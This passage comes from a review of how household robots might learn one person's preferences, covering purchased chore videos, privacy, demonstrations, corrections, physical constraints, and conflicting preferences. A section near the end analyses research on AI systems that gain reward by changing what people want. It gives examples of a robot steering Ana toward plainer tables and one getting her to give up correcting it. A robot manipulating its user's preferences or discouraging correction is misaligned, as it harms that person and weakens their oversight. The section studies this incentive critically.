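Companies are now buying such videos in large quantities. Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1, a Californian company, has about 4,000 people in 71 countries filming chores with cameras strapped to their heads. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, or about 40 hours each. A Micro1 vice president thinks robots will probably need "billions of hours". At Micro1's current rate, collecting one billion would take more than 500 years.

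Other companies recruit differently. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes people across India filming their domestic work for money. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai has launched a platform for gig workers with cameras and counts three leading AI laboratories among its customers.

The footage is cheap compared with having an expert steer a robot, but it isn't free. Jacobs reports in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* that people in Los Angeles earn about $80 for two hours of usable video. The founder of Objectways, another data company, told Yang that only about half of the footage people submit is usable. Hourly wages can be three times as high in the United States, but some of his customers will pay extra for footage of American homes because they expect Americans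 to buy the first robots.

*HubEgo-100K* (2026) lists several ways to use these videos: transferring human hand movements to robot hands, training a robot on human and robot data together, and pretraining vision-language-action models. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) explains their main attraction, which is that a robot can learn from everyday recordings and needs fewer costly demonstrations by remote control. *ActiveScale* (2026) also uses the camera's position, which shows how people move their heads, to teach robots where to look, for example when one object hides another.

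### Learning a skill is not learning a preference

None of these uses requires knowing whose kitchen was filmed. A robot learning to grip a wet plate benefits from seeing thousands of people do it, and the differences between them help it cope with new kitchens. A co-founder of MicroAGI, a German company that collects such footage, told The Free Press that "all we care about is diversity" (*I Lent My Apartment to an AI Company*).

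To learn how Ana likes her dishwasher loaded, the robot needs many recordings of her. Forty hours of video from each of 4,000 strangers can give it a sensible starting point by showing what people commonly do. TidyBot's results give a rough idea of how far such general knowledge goes. In its tests, placing objects by common sense alone was right for fewer than half of them, and using a few examples from the user doubled that share. That common sense came from text rather than video, but more video of strangers wouldn't show where Ana keeps her shirts either.

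The way companies collect the footage can also keep it from reflecting people's preferences. Micro1 gives people a list of tasks to alternate between, so someone may be cooking because cooking was next on the list. Sunain, a start-up in Los Angeles, instead asks for unscripted behaviour, such as leaving the stove to turn off a running tap. This is closer to how people naturally behave, although they know that a company will check the footage.

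MicroAGI's service, Shift, sends cleaners and cooks with cameras on their hats into people's homes, and the residents get the work done free. If they came to Ana's flat, the robot would get excellent footage of her kitchen, but it would learn how the cleaners like to wipe it rather than how Ana does.

### Consent, bystanders and privacy

A cleaner told the Free Press reporter, who lent her flat to Shift, that the company would blur her face. MicroAGI sells the videos or keeps them. Blurring hides who is in the picture, but not the post on the table, the medicines by the sink or the layout of the rooms.

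Recording at home also raises a problem of consent, because the person wearing the camera has agreed to film but their children, flatmates and guests may not have. PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026) mentions that phone calls interrupt recordings, and the caller has no way of knowing about the camera. Money complicates consent further. According to the article, some critics consider the work low-paid and potentially exploitative, while the workers it describes see it as a chance to be paid for chores they would do anyway. Even HARMONIC's researchers could release unedited external video of fewer than half of their participants.

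Privacy is harder to protect when robots learn preferences than when they learn skills. A company teaching robots to wash pans can remove faces from people's videos and pool the videos. But to do things Ana's way, her robot has to connect what it sees with her.

However, a robot may not need to keep any video. TidyBot's rules and the arrangements in Ramachandruni and Chernova's study are only lists of objects and places. A robot could make such a list inside the home, delete the images and send nothing to the manufacturer. The list would still need protection, since the contents of a bathroom cabinet can reveal an illness. But a robot that looks at the shelves once a week sees much less of family life than one that records every evening, and Ana could close any cupboard she didn't want it to see.

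### Arrangements and recordings on the three tests

Finished arrangements are task-aligned when the person made them for their own use. Ana keeps her mugs where she wants them, or at least where she can tolerate them. But an arrangement can be out of date. If she would now like the mugs nearer the kettle but hasn't moved them yet, the robot will learn where she used to want them.

No source of information takes less effort from a person than the finished arrangements in her home. They are also the most readily available source, because every lived-in home already has shelves and tables that people have arranged, and the robot needs only a camera to see them. But the robot can't learn the order of the steps from them, and they contain little information about things that nobody was likely to disturb.

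Purchased recordings are poorly aligned with the task of learning one person's preferences, however many hours a company collects. Recordings of Ana in her own kitchen would be well aligned, and she wouldn't have to do anything extra if the robot's camera were already running. But they would be available only if everyone in the home was willing to live with that camera.

Arrangements become less informative once the robot starts work. If it puts the mugs on the top shelf and finds them there a week later, Ana may like them there or may not have bothered to move them. The robot therefore has to remember which arrangements Ana made.

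## When behaviour does not show what people want from a robot

Newman's case for naturalistic behaviour assumes that what Ana does during a chore shows what she wants from the robot. That assumption can be wrong even if the robot sees everything she does. She may want the robot to do the job differently from how she does it. She may be acting from habit or because she has no better option, or the robot may have influenced her choice. She may also change her mind, or share the kitchen with someone who disagrees.

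### Wanting the robot to do it differently

The clearest test of whether people's behaviour shows what they want from a robot is a driving study, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). In it, 15 students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car did four manoeuvres in each of four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers disguised each person's driving by changing the scenery and smoothing out jerky steering, and didn't tell participants that their own style was among the options.

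They scored how defensive each style was, using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed of turns. Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one manoeuvre. But the difference was significant for only two of the four manoeuvres. When a slowing car forced a lane change, people on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The overall test also pooled about 60 data points from only 15 people, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

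Participants were also bad at recognising their own driving. On each manoeuvre, 80–93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46–67% had identified the wrong one. The style people believed was their own correlated strongly with the style they preferred (r = 0.86) but much less with how they drove (r = 0.40). One participant, watching their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

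In *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had people demonstrate household movements to a robot arm, which then produced new versions that balanced several objectives in different ways. These versions came from a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. In the first study, 10 people chose from a few of these versions. In the second, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore the range for several tasks.

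According to ELSP's news release on the paper, people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their demonstrations, and had no overall preference for human-like motion. Preferences also varied between people and between tasks, such as putting a dish in the dishwasher and closing the dishwasher. The tasks were short, and the study used only one type of robot. People may have wanted smooth movements all along but been unable to demonstrate them. Either way, a robot that copied the demonstrations would not have moved as people wanted.

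Imitating people does work for some movements. In *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), 116 people compared videos of robot handshakes and hand claps and strongly preferred those learned partly by imitation. But they were judging which looked more natural, and people expect a handshake to look human.

For chores, people's own behaviour is probably a better guide to where they want things to end up than to how they want the robot to move. If Ana puts her glass on the left, she will probably want it there whoever sets the table. But she may carry six plates at once to save a trip, and be alarmed if the robot did the same. This is a plausible guess, since neither Basu's study nor Hertel's measured preferences about finished arrangements.

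Corrections address this problem best because they concern the robot's behaviour rather than the person's own. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), the user only suggests improvements to the robot's attempts and never has to show the ideal movement. The paper proves that what the robot learns still converges on the user's preference.

Some evidence suggests that people can use corrections to teach a robot movements they can't demonstrate. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), ten people taught a robot arm to pick up an object and put it down without stopping. When they tried to guide the arm through the movement quickly, they generally needed more than five seconds. When they guided it at a comfortable speed and then corrected it, the robot learned to do the job in 3.4 seconds on average. The teaching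 took about 19 rounds of corrections and 5.4 minutes. But the researchers had chosen speed as the goal, so the study didn't test whether the result matched anyone's preferences. Hertel's study came closer to testing this, because participants judged the robot's movements by their own preferences.

Corrections also work best when the robot is already close to what the person wants. Mehta and Losey noticed that when a robot's behaviour was still far off after two demonstrations, participants kept demonstrating the whole movement.

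A robot can also imitate a demonstration to a greater or lesser degree. In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2025) make similarity to a demonstration one of several objectives. Someone still has to choose the weight that sets how much following the demonstrated path matters relative to other objectives, such as taking an efficient route.

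### Habit, ability and constraint

Suppose Ana's father, Luis, has a stiff shoulder and can't easily lift a heavy casserole dish into the high cupboard. He leaves it on the worktop, although he would rather have it out of the way. The robot could easily lift the dish, but if it learns from where Luis puts things, it will leave the dish on the worktop too.

The choice model shows how confident the robot could become in this mistake. Suppose Luis gains one point from having the dish in his preferred place and loses three points by lifting it, and β = 2. The robot starts out thinking he is equally likely to prefer the cupboard or the worktop, then sees him leave the dish on the worktop every evening. The table shows the probability the robot gives to the cupboard, which is where Luis actually prefers the dish.

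| Robot's model of Luis | After one evening | After five evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effort of lifting | 12% | 0.005% |
| Includes the effort of lifting | 50% | 48% |

A robot that ignores the effort becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. Including the effort prevents this, but doesn't reveal which place Luis prefers, because he would leave the dish on the worktop either way. Modelling a constraint can therefore prevent a false conclusion, but the robot still needs another source of information to learn the preference. Researchers have tested such modelling mostly in simulation, as in Chan, Critch and Dragan's work on robots that account for a person's biases.

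The robot also has to identify the constraint. It can measure a shelf and see that a cereal box won't fit upright, but it can't measure the pain in someone's shoulder, which may vary from day to day. Fatigue also varies. If Ana loads the dishwasher carefully at six o'clock but shoves things in at midnight because she's tired, the robot should give the midnight arrangement less weight. None of the experiments described here modelled tiredness this way.

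Controls can also prevent people from showing what they want. *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control* (2020) compared different ways of translating joystick movements into robot movements. With a mapping that suited them, people steering around an obstacle moved the joystick smoothly in all directions. With the others, they mostly pushed it in four directions or in distorted circles, and in the worst case they got stuck because no joystick movement moved the robot where they wanted. A robot that inferred preferences directly from these inputs would mistake the effects of the mapping for what people want.

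A robot's movements can also look worse when someone steers it remotely. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) had people compare clips of successful robot movements in 11 tasks. Participants preferred movements derived from videos of human hands to remotely controlled ones in 70% of comparisons. The researchers had asked them to consider stability, safety and usefulness as training data, so this wasn't a test of personal preference. But it suggests that remote demonstrations include awkward movements that nobody wanted.

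People also improve with practice. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) simulates users whose β rises steadily as they learn the controls, some faster than others. Its experiment with real people used eating tasks because the researchers had assistive robots in mind, but the ten participants were Stanford students. The experiment therefore can't show how a tremor or a stiff shoulder would affect what a robot infers.

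Habits are harder to model than constraints because a person acting out of habit could do something else. Suppose the shelf in Ana's old kitchen was too short for cereal boxes, so she laid them flat. Her new shelf is tall enough, but she still lays them flat out of habit. A robot that accounts for the shelf's height would now be more confident that she likes them that way, since she could stand them up.

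The robot might still be right to follow the habit. If Ana reaches for a mug every morning without looking, moving the mugs to a more sensible cupboard would annoy her. This is a good reason to respect her habits about things she fetches herself, but a weaker one for things only the robot handles.

### When the robot's help changes the choice

A robot can save time by predicting what someone wants and starting to help before they ask. But seeing the robot move may change the person's mind. *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 99 people, who each chose a sweet from one of three bins for a robot arm to hand over. The robot used an unobtrusive eye tracker to guess which bin each person preferred.

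In the first two rounds, the arm stayed still until people had chosen. In the third, it moved early for two-thirds of them, towards either the bin they seemed to like most or the one they seemed to like least, and stayed still for the rest. To encourage natural choices, the researchers used unfamiliar sweets, let participants keep the ones they chose and described the study as a handover game. They didn't ask anyone their preference beforehand, because asking might have affected the choice.

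The robot's movement had no statistically significant effect on which bin people chose, whether it moved towards their apparent favourite (p = 0.61) or their apparent least favourite (p = 0.75). But with 33 people in each group, the study could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from one-third of people choosing a bin to two-thirds. People did follow the robot to their apparent favourite more often than to their apparent least favourite (p = 0.028), which would happen even without any influence if the gaze predictions were better than chance. (The reported χ² of 0.242 is also too small to give that p-value, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.)

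The evidence of influence is therefore mostly indirect. After the arm moved towards an apparently unpopular bin, people's gaze predicted their final choice much less well for a while, as if they had started deciding again. One participant felt the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and changed their choice because of it. Another thought about switching but stayed with the bin the robot was already next to, to make its job easier. Both participants chose partly because of the robot, so it could be wrong to treat their choices as preferences for sweets.

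Even a robot that stayed still affected some people's choices. A few chose bins to see whether the arm could reach them all. In the group whose robot never moved early, gaze predicted 33% of choices in the third round, no better than chance. In the second round, it had predicted 44% across all participants.

Waiting might reduce the problem. A model trained on the study's data predicted people's choices with 90% accuracy, but only about one and a half seconds before they made them. A robot that waited that long would have less opportunity to influence the choice, but also less time to help.

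Another remedy is to model the influence, as Newman and colleagues recommend. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) does this for shared control. The robot shows people its estimate of what they want and takes into account that seeing it may change how they steer. A household robot could also stay still on randomly chosen evenings to check whether Ana chooses differently. This would repeat the sweets experiment in her home, but none of these studies has tried it.

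### When a robot gains by changing what people want

Influence is a bigger problem if the robot has something to gain from it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this with a model in which an AI system's actions can change the person's reward function. They write θₜ for the person's state of mind at time *t*, including their preferences. A system that maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment is maximising

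*U* = Σ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

It can increase this total by serving the person's current preferences better, or by changing θ so that they become easier to satisfy.

For example, suppose Ana likes an elaborate table. The robot sets one well enough to earn six points an evening. A plain table would earn two points at first, but after ten evenings she would be used to it and give it nine. Over *n* evenings, where *n* is more than ten, elaborate tables earn 6*n* points and plain ones earn 20 + 9(*n* − 10). If the robot plans at least 24 evenings ahead, its best strategy is to set plain tables until Ana stops wanting elaborate ones.

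Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once. They prove that if the change would let the system get a higher average reward than it otherwise could, then influencing the person is the best strategy over a long enough period.

Planning less far ahead would protect Ana's elaborate tables, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. The paper gives the example of clickbait, which pleases people immediately but makes them trust a system less later. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it. Similarly, a robot might win quick approval by stuffing clutter into a cupboard.

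The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find problems with all of them.

| Preferences used to judge the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Their preferences at the end | Gives no weight to what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Their preferences at the start | Ignores legitimate changes of mind |
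| The preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Their current preferences, with no influence allowed | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Their current preferences, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows some influence |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
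| All their possible preferences, none of which may favour inaction | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

This analysis is theoretical, and most of its examples involve chatbots and recommender systems. The incentive is also weaker for many of the methods covered earlier. BLR-HAC, for instance, updates its estimate after each correction and doesn't plan how to change Ana's preferences over several weeks. A robot trained to minimise corrections over a year would be more worrying, because it could succeed by getting her to give up on correcting it.

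Even without that incentive, a robot can mistake the effects of its own behaviour for a preference. If mugs stay on the top shelf only because the robot put them there, it may conclude that Ana wants them there. Remembering which arrangements Ana made herself would help the robot notice a change, but wouldn't show whether she was happy with the change.

### Preferences that change or conflict

Ana's preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. Suppose she puts her glass on the left for 90 evenings, then switches to the right. A robot that gives every evening equal weight would need another 90 evenings to rate the two sides equally likely. If it reduced the weight of its earlier evidence by 10% each evening, it would favour the right after only seven. But a week of visitors who put their glasses on the right could then mislead it, and by next December it would have forgotten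 how she likes the table set at Christmas.

Researchers have tested faster adaptation, but mainly with simulated changes in preference, such as the sudden switch that BLR-HAC recovered from. De Heuvel and colleagues' navigation method, evaluated in simulation and then on two real robots, lets people adjust the weights of different objectives without retraining the robot. This makes it easy for the robot to act on a changed preference, but it still has to find out that the preference has changed.

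A preference that seems to have changed may also reflect a different situation. In Basu's study, the gap between people's own driving and the style they preferred depended significantly on the manoeuvre. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) deals with this by storing people's preferences as rules and combining them with information about the current situation. The paper tests this method in a user study and with real robots indoors. A similar robot could keep one rule for weekday dinners and another for Christmas.

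Shared homes cause a different problem. If Ana keeps moving the mugs to the kettle and her flatmate keeps moving them back to the sink, a robot that doesn't track who moved them will mistake two strong, opposite preferences for one person's indifference. The robot can avoid this by learning each person's preferences separately, but it then has less evidence about each of them. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that sparse feedback makes learning for individual users unstable, and propose learning representative reward functions from a diverse group instead. This could give Ana's robot a better starting point, but it wouldn't resolve her disagreement with her flatmate.

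Oliehoek and Siebert describe Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, a method that combines demonstrations from several people and then interactively adjusts the balance between their reward functions. The result depends on who makes the adjustments. If only Ana answers the robot's questions, it will probably follow her preference about the mugs over her flatmate's.

The robot can resolve some conflicts without a compromise. It can put Ana's glass on the left and her flatmate's on the right, as long as it knows where each sits. For shared things, Ana and her flatmate have to agree or take turns, and the robot can't infer a fair decision from their separate preferences alone. Newman lists conflicting goals as a subject for future research.

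### Holding back and asking

When behaviour is ambiguous, the robot can also help less. *SARI* (2022) describes a robot arm that learns to help with tasks a person repeats. In a user study with three tasks the robot had learned, people spent less time steering, and the robot spent less time working against them. When they started a task it hadn't learned, the robot detected this and gave back control. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) similarly bases the robot's help on how well it can explain the person's input.

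A robot that holds back avoids giving unwanted help, but it also won't put Luis's casserole dish in the cupboard. To do that, it has to ask him or try the cupboard and see how he reacts. The experiments on requested feedback showed that robots can choose informative questions, but none tested a robot that asked because someone's everyday behaviour had more than one explanation.

Such a robot would also have to recognise the ambiguity. It will see no reason to ask Luis unless it accounts for the effort of lifting and so remains unsure what he wants. Modelling constraints and asking questions therefore work better together than either does alone.

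How the robot asks matters too. Most of Basu's participants preferred the style they thought was their own, so if the car had asked whether it should drive like them, many would probably have said yes and been unhappy with the result. They could give a more useful answer after riding in the car. Similarly, the robot could put the dish in the cupboard once, show Luis where it is and ask whether he wants it kept there.
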